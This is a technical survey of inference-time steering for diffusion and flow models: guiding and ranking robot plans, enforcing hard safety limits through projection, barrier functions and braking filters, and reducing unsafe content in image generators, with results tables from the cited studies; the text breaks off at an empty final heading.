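In a toy example, Wang and colleagues found that guided diffusion produced samples resembling the sum of the two distributions, while stochastic sampling produced samples resembling their product. The comparison with a sum is loose, since adding the gradients of two log-probabilities gives the gradient of the log of their product. At each noise level, guidance pushes samples toward a product, but that product changes whenever the noise falls, and a single step is too short for the samples to catch up.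 The denoising network also learned from noisy versions of real demonstrations, so its predictions get worse once guidance has pulled a plan away from its training data.

Stochastic sampling repeats a prediction step several times at each noise level so that the plan can settle before the target distribution changes. In each round, the sampler makes a guided prediction of the clean plan, then adds noise to return to the same level. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approach a distribution through many small random moves. It changes only four lines of the guided diffusion code, but using four rounds per level requires four times as many network runs.

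### The maze, the blocks and the kitchen

For the maze test, Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on 4 million steps of collision-free movement. They steered it with 100 sketches, some of which ran through walls, and sampled 32 plans for each sketch. The table shows the distance from the sketch for the selected plan and for the average plan. The selected plan is the closest of the 32 for every method except random sampling.

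| Method | Selected plan | Average plan | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Output perturbation | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2% |
| Post-hoc ranking | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Biased initialisation | 0.11 | 0.14 | 6% |
| Guided diffusion | 0.11 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Stochastic sampling | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1% |

Ranking kept collisions at 1% but could only choose among routes already in the batch. Guided diffusion followed the sketches more closely but collided more often. Stochastic sampling followed them most closely and collided only 1% of the time.

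Ranking also improved the selected plans of the steered methods. The average guided plan was 0.18 from the sketch, farther than the best of 32 unguided plans. The average plan from stochastic sampling was closer than either, at 0.12. A plan from stochastic sampling took 40 runs of the network, while a batch of 32 unguided plans took 320.

Ranking did not help a second policy, an action chunking transformer whose plans were nearly all the same. Its selected and average plans were both 0.26 from the sketch. Output perturbation raised this policy's collision rate from 16% to 35%, because the corrections put it in places it could not recover from.

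In the second test, a simulated arm stacked four blocks, and the user drew a path in virtual reality toward the block the arm should move next.

| Method | Intended block | Completed the move | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc ranking | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Guidance throughout | 86% | 15% | 15% |
| Guidance off in the later steps | 83% | 84% | 67% |

The early, noisy steps largely determine which block the arm goes to, and the later ones set its exact movement. When guidance was applied throughout, the arm copied the curve of the hand-drawn sketch, which usually made the grasp fail. When Wang and colleagues switched guidance off for the second half of the noise levels, the arm still went to the intended block but moved in a straight line, as in its training data. Early guidance also worked best for Kim and colleagues' images.

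The third test used a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. The policy had learned from 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in the microwave and 60 of putting it in the sink. While the arm was moving, the user tried to switch it to a different action. Without steering, the arm successfully did what the user wanted in 34% of trials. The rate was 32% with guided diffusion and 55% with stochastic sampling. Pushing the arm by hand changed its course most reliably, in 89% of trials, but only 30% of trials also ended in success.

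Stochastic sampling also had a drawback, since the arm failed at whatever it was attempting in 27% of trials, compared with 10% without steering. The guided diffusion result came from weak guidance, because stronger settings made the movements incoherent. The kitchen comparison left out ranking and the block comparison left out stochastic sampling, so the tests don't show which of the two works better for handling objects.

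### Steering toward rare behavior

Most later work keeps the guided denoising steps and changes the score, as *VG-Steer* (2026) notes. A distance to a sketch cannot represent a goal such as "turn on the light", so *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) lets the user supply pictures of wanted and unwanted outcomes.

A separate network, called a dynamics model, takes the current camera picture and a planned action chunk and predicts the outcome. Its prediction is an embedding, a list of numbers that an image-recognition network assigns to a picture, with similar scenes getting similar numbers. If ẑ is the predicted embedding, zᵢ⁺ are the embeddings of the wanted pictures and zⱼ⁻ those of the unwanted ones, the score is

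log Σ exp(−‖zᵢ⁺ − ẑ‖²/σ) − log Σ exp(−‖zⱼ⁻ − ẑ‖²/σ)

The nearest wanted picture dominates the first sum, so a plan only has to approach one wanted picture. The constant σ controls how strongly the nearest one dominates. Summing the squared distances instead would pull the plan toward every picture at once, which did not work in practice, since one movement can't both press a button and open a drawer.

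DynaGuide follows the gradient of this score and uses the repeated steps of Wang and colleagues, with four rounds at each noise level. Du and Song compared it with drawing five plans and keeping the one that scored highest under the same dynamics model. The two methods need a similar number of policy-network runs, but DynaGuide also computes a gradient through the dynamics model in every round.

The simulated robot worked at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and three loose cubes. With the fixed parts, DynaGuide produced the wanted behavior in 70% of trials on average, 8.7 times as often as the base model. The cubes were small and randomly placed. With them, DynaGuide still did better than the base model, but choosing among five plans did not.

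Du and Song then removed most of the demonstrations of turning on the switch from the policy's training data. With only 1% of them left, DynaGuide still turned on the switch in 40% of trials, and it consistently beat choosing among five plans when such demonstrations were scarce. Choosing among more plans would probably have narrowed the gap.

They also steered a publicly available policy that uses a real robot arm to put cups on saucers. The arm took the cup of the requested color in 72.5% of trials. When a grey cup stood in front of a red one, it found the red one 80% of the time. Steering doubled how often the arm touched a computer mouse, which the policy had never learned to handle, though the arm still went for the cups more often.

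A policy trained to take a picture of the goal as input was nearly perfect on the fixed parts when the pictures matched the scene. When the pictures showed the robot and the other objects in the wrong places, its success rate fell below 10%, and DynaGuide's was 5.4 times as high. Retraining can therefore work better than steering for goals the developers anticipated.

### One scorer, used both ways

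Attarian, Vyse and colleagues (2026), in *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers*, also used the same scorer for ranking and guidance, and neither method was better in every case. Their scorer, called a verifier, learns from the base model's successful and failed attempts. One version predicts whether an action belongs to a successful attempt, and another predicts how soon success will follow. Ranking picks the highest-scoring of ten action chunks, while guidance follows the verifier's gradient at the clean estimate.

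The table shows success rates in simulation. In Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them, and in Square, an arm fits a square part onto a peg. The four rows for these tasks use the first version of the verifier. The last row uses the second version to steer π0.5, a large general-purpose robot model, on 11 tasks that were not part of its final round of training.

| Test | Base model | Best of 10 | Guidance |
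|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, object positions given | 56.6% | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| Square, object positions given | 78.2% | 86.0% | 85.5% |
| Transport, from camera images | 58.1% | 71.9% | 60.7% |
| Square, from camera images | 70.1% | 83.5% | 77.6% |
| 11 tasks with π0.5 | 25.5% | 56.3% | 75.3% |

The π0.5 results suggest that guidance helps most when the base model rarely succeeds. On the five tasks where π0.5 alone succeeded less than 20% of the time, guidance beat ranking by an average of 30 percentage points. On the other six, its lead averaged 9 points, which may be partly because ranking left less room for improvement on these easier tasks.

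Attarian and colleagues helped both ranking and guidance in the first four rows. A policy trained on a single task can become almost deterministic, which effectively reduces best-of-10 to best-of-1, so they stopped training early to keep the outputs varied. They also chose the best guidance strength for each of these tasks.

A bad verifier hurt guidance much more than ranking. When Attarian and colleagues trained the success classifier on another policy's attempts at Transport, ranking lowered success slightly, from 56.6% to 54.3%, but guidance cut it to 13.6%. Ranking can only choose among the base model's own plans, while guidance with a misleading score can push the policy toward movements that the base model would never produce.

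### Steering with learned values

Reinforcement learning offers another scorer, a critic that estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given situation. *Steering Diffusion Policies with Value-Guided Denoising* (Ye, 2025) used a critic's gradient to steer a fixed diffusion policy. On simulated manipulation tasks, the steered policy succeeded substantially more often than earlier methods that combined reinforcement learning and diffusion.

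*QPILOTS* (2026) evaluates the critic at the clean estimate and compares this form of steering with ranking. Across 50 simulated tasks, the steered policies succeeded 89% to 90% of the time after practice, against 49% for a method that picks the best of 32 actions. Only part of this gap comes from the gradient, because the ranking method also trained its critic differently and each method learned from its own practice. In a closer comparison, which left π0.5 unchanged and trained the critic the same way for both methods, choosing among five actions still ended with a much lower success rate than steering.

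Three methods that applied a critic's gradient to noisy actions reached only 58% to 67% on the 50 tasks, which supports using the clean estimate. Averaging over several predicted outcomes instead of using one estimate raised the success rate only from 89% to 90%. This fits the slow improvement that Dandapanthula and Boffi derived.

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds on biased initialisation, training a small second policy to choose starting noise that leads to good actions. The method doesn't change the denoising steps, so it works without access to the main policy's weights. But it needs a lot of practice. With the amount of data that Attarian and colleagues allowed, it succeeded at Transport only 25% of the time, far less often than the unsteered policy. It outperformed both of their methods on the π0.5 tasks once it had enough practice.

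### When ranking is enough

Ranking works well when the base model generates plans with the wanted movement fairly often and scoring them takes little compute. A batch of five plans has an 83% chance of containing at least one suitable plan if 30% of the model's plans are suitable, but only a 14% chance if 3% are.

In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah (2026) score candidate plans with very little computation. At the start of a task, a vision-language model uses the camera picture to draw the path the gripper should follow. For each candidate plan, the system projects the gripper's future positions onto the picture and measures how far they lie from that path. This takes less than a millisecond, so the robot can choose among five candidates while running at 15 Hz.

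The method needs no gradient and no training. It raised success by an average of 12.6 percentage points in simulation and 35 points on real robots, where Zhang and Shah tested two policies on two tasks each, with 50 trials per task. In simulation, using more than eight candidates did not raise success further. The largest improvement was on stacking blocks, the hardest task, possibly because the policy's proposals vary more when its uncertainty is high. A related method that chose among simple preset movements instead of a trained policy's proposals never succeeded. Because the path stays fixed, the method may work poorly if the scene changes quickly.

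A scorer that takes little compute also has to suit the task. *Steering Your Generalists* introduced a method that ranks the actions of general-purpose robot policies using a value function learned from recorded data. When Attarian and colleagues applied the method to π0.5, average success fell from 25.5% to 17.2%, probably because the scorer had not been trained on those tasks.

On harder tasks, the batch may contain no good candidates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning*, tested two ranking methods on a real robot. Ranking raised the success rate from 54% to about 70% for handling a mug, but only from 8% to between 10% and 13% for closing a zip with two arms.

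VLA-Pilot, the paper's own method, reached 75% and 39%. It draws 32 plans, then for ten rounds copies the promising ones, adds some noise and uses the base model to denoise them again. Like particle methods, it needs no gradient, so the score can be a short program that a language model writes for the task. In a simulated test with the same scoring, repeated refinement succeeded 65% of the time, selection alone 54% and the base model 50%. But each steering decision took 2.4 seconds, far too slow for a robot that has to react to a moving person.

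### Wishes about order and timing

Some user preferences concern the order of whole actions, such as picking up the red cube before the blue one, and have no useful gradient. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) handles them with a two-level policy. The upper level is a map of task phases and the permitted transitions between them, and the lower level controls the arm.

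A vision-language model turns the user's sentence into a second map that accepts only suitable sequences, and the system keeps the sequences that both maps allow. It then replays recorded demonstrations through the combined map and discards those that break the new rule. The remaining demonstrations supply example movements for the controller, which stays unchanged. The robot followed the user's wish in 71% of simulated trials and 92.5% of real ones.

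Timing also matters because a robot usually finishes an action chunk before it takes new instructions. The policy in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead generates one action at a time and recomputes the guidance for each. This made little difference when a user wanted a real arm to grasp a mug by a particular part, with success rates of 90% to 95%, compared with 85% for guided chunks. When the arm had to avoid a fast-moving obstacle, it succeeded 55% to 65% of the time with the new method and 5% with guided chunks.

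Faster updates do not resolve a conflict between the guidance and the task. In some simulated trials, the guidance pushing the arm away from an obstacle cancelled the upward movement needed to lift an object. In others, the arm hit the obstacle because its training data contained no suitable path around it.

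## Enforcing hard safety limits on robot plans

A hard safety limit, such as "never touch the person", has to hold on every run, whereas occasionally picking up the wrong cup is only a nuisance. Engineers write such a limit as a safe set S, which contains every plan that obeys it. A method with a safety guarantee returns only plans in S, as long as its assumptions hold.

### Why guidance gives no guarantee

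Guidance pushes a plan away from forbidden areas while the base model pulls it toward familiar movements, and the plan settles where the two balance. Suppose the base model would place a waypoint around 0, with variance v, but only positions from 1 upward are safe. If the penalty for an unsafe position x is λ(1 − x)², the most likely position lies a fraction 2λv/(1 + 2λv) of the way to safety, the same fraction as in the earlier example of exact tilting. That fraction is about 95% when λv = 10, and no finite λ raises it to 100%. Developers can aim beyond the boundary, but samples still scatter around the target, and some may be unsafe.

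Stronger guidance also interferes more with the task. Fiedler, Vahl and Zhang tested this in *Dynamically Constraining Diffusion Policies During Inference* on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. They declared the left half of the workspace off limits. Without steering, about 105 of the 200 actions in a run landed there, and the average score was 0.96 out of 1. Their method shifts forbidden actions toward the permitted side during denoising and partly replaces them with random ones. At the strongest setting, forbidden actions fell to 3.8 per run and the score fell to 0.475.

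Part of that loss is unavoidable when half the workspace is off limits, and some of the remaining violations may come from runs that started in the forbidden half. When only a tenth was off limits, the same setting removed every forbidden action and the score stayed at 0.92.

### Projecting every noisy step

Projection replaces a plan x with the closest plan in the safe set S, the z in S that minimises ‖z − x‖². If the sampler does this after every denoising step, including the last, the finished plan is in S whenever the solver succeeds. Speed limits are easy to solve for, because any blend of two plans within the limit is also within it. Obstacles are harder, because a blend of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right can run through it, and a numerical solver can get stuck there or run out of time.

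The other difficulty is that early plans are mostly noise. Suppose a speed limit allows consecutive waypoints to be at most 1 cm apart. In a very noisy plan, the waypoints are scattered at random, so projection has to turn the plan into an almost motionless path. The network was not trained on such smooth plans at that noise level, so its next prediction may be poor.

### A safe region that tightens

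Barrier methods allow violations early on and remove them gradually. A barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a single obstacle, h(x) could be the distance to the obstacle minus a safety margin.

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, start with a region large enough to contain the initial noise and shrink it to the real safe set by the last step. They use a relaxed barrier

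h̃(x, t) = h(x) + ε(t)

where ε starts at least as large as the initial violation and falls to zero. If the noise starts at h = −16 and ε falls steadily from 16, the sample must satisfy h ≥ −8 halfway through and h ≥ 0 at the end.

At each step of length Δt, the sampler adds the smallest correction that achieves

h̃(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h̃(now)

with αΔt between 0 and 1. The proof is short. If h̃ is not negative now, it cannot be negative after the next step, and it was not negative at the start. At the end h̃ equals h, so the finished sample is safe. The sampler draws the random noise for a step before it computes the correction, so the proof covers every possible draw. A controller for a physical robot has no such advantage, since it cannot measure a disturbance before reacting.

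Corrections change the distribution less when the noise is high. Gadginmath and colleagues bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model by the average of

½ · Σ ‖u‖²Δt / g²

where u is the correction at a step and g measures the fresh noise there. Doubling g divides the cost of the same correction by four, which favors correcting early.

But an exact limit has to be enforced to the end of sampling, even though early guidance was enough to send the arm to the block a user wanted. In an image test with one random seed, part of the picture had to match a photograph of a window. The result looked the same when Gadginmath and colleagues switched the corrections off for the last 5% of sampling. Switching them off for the last 30% erased the fine lines in the glass, and switching them off for the last 60% also erased the view through the window.

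The implemented method does not quite match the proof. The exact condition depends on h at the next sample, which is usually a complicated function of the correction. The code instead approximates h as linear near the current sample, which gives a one-line formula for the smallest correction. Shorter steps reduce the approximation error, but Gadginmath and colleagues do not prove a bound on how much it can accumulate. They found no violations in the finished samples from their main experiments.

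One of those experiments used Push-T with a limit on how sharply the planned path could bend. The ordinary policy broke the limit 14 times per run on average, and the corrected policy never did in 100 runs. Both had an average reward of 0.92, but the correction raised the time per sample from 47 to 63 milliseconds. Bending depends only on the planned waypoints, whereas collision avoidance also requires a model of how actions move the robot and its surroundings, so Gadginmath and colleagues leave it to future work.

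The guarantee also depends on h correctly separating safe samples from unsafe ones. In preliminary tests with image classifiers as barriers, the classifiers sometimes gave unsafe samples high scores, so the method made no correction, and the proof held only for a "safe" set that included unsafe samples.

### Planning all the corrections together

Making the smallest correction at each step means waiting until the boundary is close, and the sample may then slide along the edge of the safe region. Liu, Zhang and You (2026), in *AegisFlow*, choose the corrections for the whole sampling run together, by minimising

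∫ (½λ‖u‖² + βB(x, t)) dt + Ψ(x_final)

Here λ and β are weights, Ψ is low for good finished plans, and B grows without limit as the sample approaches the boundary. A run that reaches the boundary has infinite cost, so the best corrections keep the sample away from it. The proof assumes that the sample starts inside the safe region, that the region does not change too quickly, and that B rises steeply enough.

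Finding the best corrections exactly is intractable, so the algorithm samples a complete plan, uses the gradients of B and Ψ along the way to improve the corrections, and starts again. It repeats this process 15 times in the maze test. The proof does not cover this approximation, and Liu and colleagues suggest keeping a step-by-step barrier correction as a backup.

In the maze test, the lowest barrier values along the planned paths were 0.049 and 0.071 for the two obstacles, compared with 0.020 and 0.041 for the best step-by-step method. Producing the wider margin took 44 seconds per plan instead of four to five. On a simulated arm that had to avoid pillars and extra forbidden zones, AegisFlow reached the goal without a violation in 98% of runs. An existing projection method did equally well but needed more steps.

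### Constraining only the predicted plan

DiRecT, the method of Giaretta and colleagues, leaves the noisy plan free to cross obstacles and corrects the clean estimate instead. Each step works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary denoising step and compute the clean estimate x̂₀ of the result.
2. Find a plan z in S that is close to x̂₀ and, if desired, has a low cost, such as a short path.
3. Shift the noisy plan by α·(z − x̂₀).

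The factor α is the weight of the clean plan in the noisy plan, so moving a predicted waypoint by 10 cm moves the corresponding noisy waypoint by 1 cm when α = 0.1 and by 9 cm when α = 0.9.

After the last step, DiRecT returns z itself, so the finished plan is in S if the solver finds a safe plan at that point. Repairing an ordinary finished plan with the same solver would give the same guarantee. The earlier corrections give the final repair a better starting point, a plan that the base model has already adapted to the limits.

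Giaretta and colleagues (June 2026) tested the method on a ball crossing a simulated maze, with obstacles absent from the training data. In each trial, a simple controller made the ball follow one sampled plan. The table gives averages over 100 trials in the "broad" version. A safe run is one without a collision, even if the ball didn't reach its goal.

| Method | Safe plans | Safe runs | Steps inside obstacles | Task score | Seconds |
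|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% | 45.9 | 1.60 | 0.3 |
| Gradient guidance | 4% | 4% | 25.5 | 1.59 | 3.6 |
| Projection | 100% | 22% | 42.0 | 1.12 | 46.4 |
| SafeDiffuser, best version | 100% | 52% | 9.7 | 0.91 | 486.6 |
| DiRecT | 100% | 97% | 0.5 | 1.50 | 17.7 |

SafeDiffuser is an earlier barrier method, and its other two versions were safe in only 4% of runs.

Every projected plan met the specified safety constraints, but only 22% of the runs were safe. Giaretta and colleagues found that projection and the barrier methods often produced plans that went through the maze's own walls. The safe set described only the new obstacles, so avoiding the walls depended on what the base model had learned. That knowledge no longer helped once a correction had moved a plan far from the training data. The ball could not follow a path through a wall, which probably explains how it ended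 up in the obstacles. Because a guarantee covers only the specified limits, a plan also has to stay close to what the base model would do.

In the harder "narrow" version, 94% of DiRecT's runs were safe, compared with 78% for projection. Projection's task score was only 0.16, a tenth of the unsteered score, which means many of its safe runs accomplished little. DiRecT took 98 seconds per plan and projection took 113, which is far too slow for a robot working near a moving person.

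Shorter plans take less time to compute. In a version of the pillar task where the simulated arm replanned after every four actions, DiRecT took 0.7 seconds per plan, and all 100 runs were safe and successful. Gradient guidance, which has no safety guarantee, was safe in 88% of runs, compared with 77% for projection, whose guarantee holds only when the solver succeeds and the robot follows the plan.

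### Repairing the plan once at the end

Giaretta and colleagues also compared DiRecT with a filter that repairs plans, sampling freely and projecting only the finished plan. Twenty simulated robots had to circle a central block without hitting it or one another, and the model that generated their paths had been trained on one robot at a time. For each of 100 starting positions, the system generated 128 candidate sets of paths and succeeded if at least one was free of collisions.

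Under the tightest speed limit, the final repair succeeded for 1% of starting positions and DiRecT for all of them. Under the loosest limit, both succeeded every time. The final repair was therefore enough when the robots had room to adjust, and it was much faster, taking about 10 seconds against DiRecT's 127 in the tightest case. When the robots had little room, the unsteered paths contained too many conflicts for the solver to resolve in its fixed number of iterations.

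### Filters that act while the robot moves

A plan that was safe when the robot sampled it can become unsafe if a person reaches across the table. A filter on finished actions can keep checking each one while the arm moves.

A reactive barrier filter applies the barrier idea to the robot's position instead of the sampling process. Let h be the distance between the arm and a hand. The filter changes each command as little as possible so that

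dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose α is 2 per second and the hand is 10 cm away. The gap may then shrink by at most 20 cm per second. If the hand approaches at 30 cm per second, the arm has to back away at 10 cm per second or more. The arm avoids the hand but leaves its planned path, often moving into positions that the demonstrations don't cover.

PACS, the braking filter of Römer and colleagues, changes only the speed. It turns the policy's action chunk into a smooth path through all the waypoints, within the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. It then repeats a check 1,000 times a second:

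1. Plan to continue briefly along the path and then brake to a stop on it.
2. Compute every place that the arm and the person could occupy until the arm has stopped.
3. If the two regions do not overlap, continue. Otherwise, carry out the last braking plan that passed the check.

In the second step, called reachability analysis, the filter considers every position a hand could reach before the arm stops. If the hand can move at up to 2 metres per second and the arm needs a tenth of a second to stop, that covers every position within 20 cm of the hand, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay. Because the arm starts in a safe state and always has a checked braking plan in reserve, it can stop in time whatever the policy proposes next.

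The proof assumes known bounds on how fast people and objects move, on errors in measuring their positions, and on how far the arm strays from its path. In the strict mode, the arm must stop before contact is possible, but a person can still bump into the stationary arm. A second mode, for tasks such as taking an object from someone's hand, allows contact below an energy threshold. For a hand, the threshold was 0.265 joules if the hand could move away and 0.014 joules if the arm could trap it.

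Römer and colleagues compared the filters on three simulated tasks, in which the arm had to lift a cube, move a can or fit a square part onto a peg while a ball moved over the tabletop. The table shows the share of 100 runs in which the arm completed the task.

| Controller and filter | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
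| Joint controller, no filter | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Joint controller, reactive filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

The drop from 91% to about 70% came from the change of controller, not from braking. The standard controller steers the gripper's position, whereas both filters command the arm's joints directly, and the joint controller averaged 70% even with braking switched off. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop to small errors in translating gripper positions into joint angles, which matter most when fitting the square part. Compared with the joint controller without braking, PACS scored almost the same and the reactive filter scored 66 points lower.

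Planning a path through the whole chunk also mattered. A version of PACS that handled one action at a time averaged only 41% to 44%.

Römer and colleagues ran each combination of task and policy on a real robot arm 30 times with and without PACS. SmolVLA is a small general-purpose robot model that uses flow sampling. The feeding trials used a printed face with a cut-out mouth.

| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time in violation, no filter |
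|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks, diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking a block from a hand, diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Taking a block from a hand, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% |

On average, 80% of runs succeeded with PACS and 79% without it. Every unfiltered run broke the safety limit at least once, and no filtered run did. Zero violations in 120 runs would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 2.5%, so confidence in the filter depends mainly on the proof and its assumptions.

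The reactive filter succeeded 43% of the time on the real sorting task, far better than in simulation but still well below PACS. Successful runs took an average of 36 seconds with the reactive filter and 33 with PACS, so avoiding the person was no faster than waiting. The policy received camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so its inputs still resembled the demonstrations when the arm was slowed.

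### The form of a correction and its timing

The reactive filter and PACS both act after sampling, but their results differ because the reactive filter changes the path and PACS changes only the speed. Projection and DiRecT both act during sampling, and both produced only safe plans in the broad maze, but DiRecT's plans were far easier to carry out. The test with twenty robots better isolates the effect of timing, since the same solver succeeded when it worked throughout sampling and failed when it worked only at the end.

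The best form of correction depends on the obstacle. Braking suits a person who will soon move away, but not a fixed obstacle like the box in Guo and Kavraki's test. Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work on replanning.

A filter can also choose a different route if it has access to the policy's distribution over paths. Suppose a policy usually steers a robot arm to the left of a hand and sometimes to the right, and the left is blocked. A filter that makes the smallest change to the left path may stop the arm or squeeze it through a gap, even though the right is clear. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) instead looks for the safe path that departs least from the policy's whole distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The right path can then count as a small change because the policy already takes it sometimes.

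None of these studies tests all the methods together, and their results are hard to compare. Giaretta and colleagues report 129 to 487 seconds per plan for the three versions of SafeDiffuser in the broad maze, while Liu and colleagues report about five seconds for SafeDiffuser in a similar maze. Giaretta and colleagues added equations for the ball's motion to the limits and used a general-purpose solver. They also counted collisions when the ball followed the plan, whereas Liu and colleagues measured clearance on the plan itself. Neither maze contained a moving person, and Römer and colleagues did not test PACS against any method that corrects plans during sampling.

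## Keeping unsafe content out of generated images

Nobody has an equation for violence or nudity in a picture, as there is for keeping a robot 20 cm from a hand, so safeguards for image generators depend on learned judgments. A checker for finished images uses a classifier, while safety guidance uses either what the generator has learned about the unwanted content or a set of unsafe examples.

### Checking the finished image

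Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators, came with a simple checker. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that give a picture and its description similar embeddings. El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGuard*, describe how it works:

1. CLIP turns the finished image into an embedding e.
2. The checker compares e with 17 stored embeddings, each representing an unwanted concept. For a stored embedding c, the cosine similarity is e·c / (‖e‖‖c‖), which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
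3. If any similarity exceeds the threshold for that concept, the checker replaces the image with a black one.

Stable Diffusion's developers published the safety checker's stored embeddings but not the words behind them. Researchers later worked out that all 17 main concepts concerned nudity, so the checker let violent and gory pictures through. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) found three further concepts that the checker treats as especially sensitive.

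Checkers also block harmless pictures. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) shows that NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, flags swimwear and sports clothing. Raising the threshold reduces such errors but lets more unsafe images pass.

Checking the prompt can't replace checking the image. For *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three experts labeled images generated from four collections of prompts. In one collection, every prompt was highly offensive, but only 23% of the images were unsafe. In another, about 1% of the prompts were clearly offensive, but 54% of the images were unsafe.

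Some users get unsafe images without asking for them. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion with the word "body" preceded by a nationality, for 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, but for "japanese body" the figure was over 75%. A perfect checker would black out more than three in four images for that prompt, and resampling would take more than four draws on average to find an acceptable one. Safety guidance is meant to make the first image usable.

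### Adding an unsafe text to the guidance

Safe Latent Diffusion extends classifier-free guidance. Besides the usual runs of the network with and without the user's prompt c, each step includes a third run with a text u that lists 20 unwanted things, such as violence, nudity, drug use and weapons. The combined noise prediction is

ε̃ = ε(xₜ) + s·[ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ) − μ·(ε(xₜ, u) − ε(xₜ))]

The first difference in the brackets draws the image toward the prompt, and the subtracted one pushes it away from the unwanted content. When μ = 0, the formula is ordinary classifier-free guidance at scale s.

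The method sets μ separately for every number in the latent. If d is the difference ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, u) at that position, then

μ = min(1, k·|d|) if d < λ, and μ = 0 otherwise

Schramowski and colleagues recommend a threshold λ between 0 and 0.03 and a k between 100 and 3,000. With k = 1,000, a d of −0.0005 gives μ = 0.5, and any d below −0.001 gives the full correction. The method skips the correction during the first steps to preserve the picture's composition. It also adds momentum, which strengthens the correction where its direction stays the same from step to step.

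Stronger settings remove more unsafe content but also reduce image quality more on harmless prompts. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the medium, strong and maximum settings removed 58%, 80% and 92% of the unsafe images. FID on harmless prompts worsened from 24.0 at the medium setting to 27.7 at strong and 33.4 at maximum.

*SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) traces some of the method's failures to the formula for μ. The cap of 1 limits the correction even for very unsafe prompts. The correction also shrinks as the two predictions get closer, so it is weak where the prompt pulls the image in almost the same direction as the unsafe text. The condition d < λ also holds in many harmless parts of the picture, so strong settings alter the background too.

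Mild guidance can increase unsafe content. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts meant to get past safeguards, Kil and colleagues found more nudity with the weak and medium settings than with no guidance. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern, but Yu and Moon found a small improvement.

### Removing unsafe directions from the prompt

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, change the prompt's embeddings instead of the noise prediction. The generator receives a prompt as a series of embeddings, one per token. The developers list unwanted terms, and the embeddings of those terms span an unsafe subspace, which contains every direction that a mixture of them can produce. SAFREE then works as follows:

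1. For each token, average the embeddings of all the other tokens and measure how far that average lies from the unsafe subspace.
2. Flag the token if leaving it out puts the average more than 1% farther away than leaving out the other tokens typically does.
3. Remove the part of each flagged embedding that lies in the unsafe subspace.

If embeddings had two coordinates and the first were the unsafe direction, an embedding of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). A second projection keeps the result within the space spanned by the prompt's embeddings. Yoon and colleagues prefer projection to deleting the word because deletion can make the prompt incoherent and lower the image's quality.

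The generator uses the filtered prompt only for the first few steps and then returns to the original. The number of filtered steps is

10·sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p′))

rounded to a whole number, where p is the original prompt embedding and p′ the projected one. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula gives five steps if the projection leaves the prompt's direction unchanged and nine if it reverses it. SAFREE also weakens some image features linked to the flagged words.

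### Steering away from unsafe examples

Words may describe unwanted content poorly, so two later methods use example images. Safe Denoiser, as *Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) describes it, starts by dividing all possible images into safe and unsafe ones. Let q be the probability that the base model will turn xₜ into an unsafe image. The clean estimate is an average over both kinds of outcome:

x̂₀ = (1 − q)·x̂_safe + q·x̂_unsafe

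Solving for the average safe outcome gives

x̂_safe = x̂₀ + (q / (1 − q))·(x̂₀ − x̂_unsafe)

The push away from unsafe images is therefore weak when the risk q is small and grows quickly as q increases. The factor is 0.11 when q = 10% and 9 when q = 90%. If q and x̂_unsafe were known exactly, the steering would be exact for a yes-or-no constraint, but a limited set of examples can provide only estimates of them.

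Safety-Guided Flow also repels the forming image from stored unsafe examples. Developers can add either method to SAFREE.

Sampling can also follow the gradient of the logarithm of a safety classifier's score on the clean estimate. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that this requires the score to be proportional to the true probability of safety, and that ranking images correctly is not enough. If one classifier's score is the square of another's, a filter can make identical decisions with either by adjusting its threshold. But the logarithm of the squared score has twice the gradient, so guidance would push twice as hard and produce different images.

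### When and where to steer

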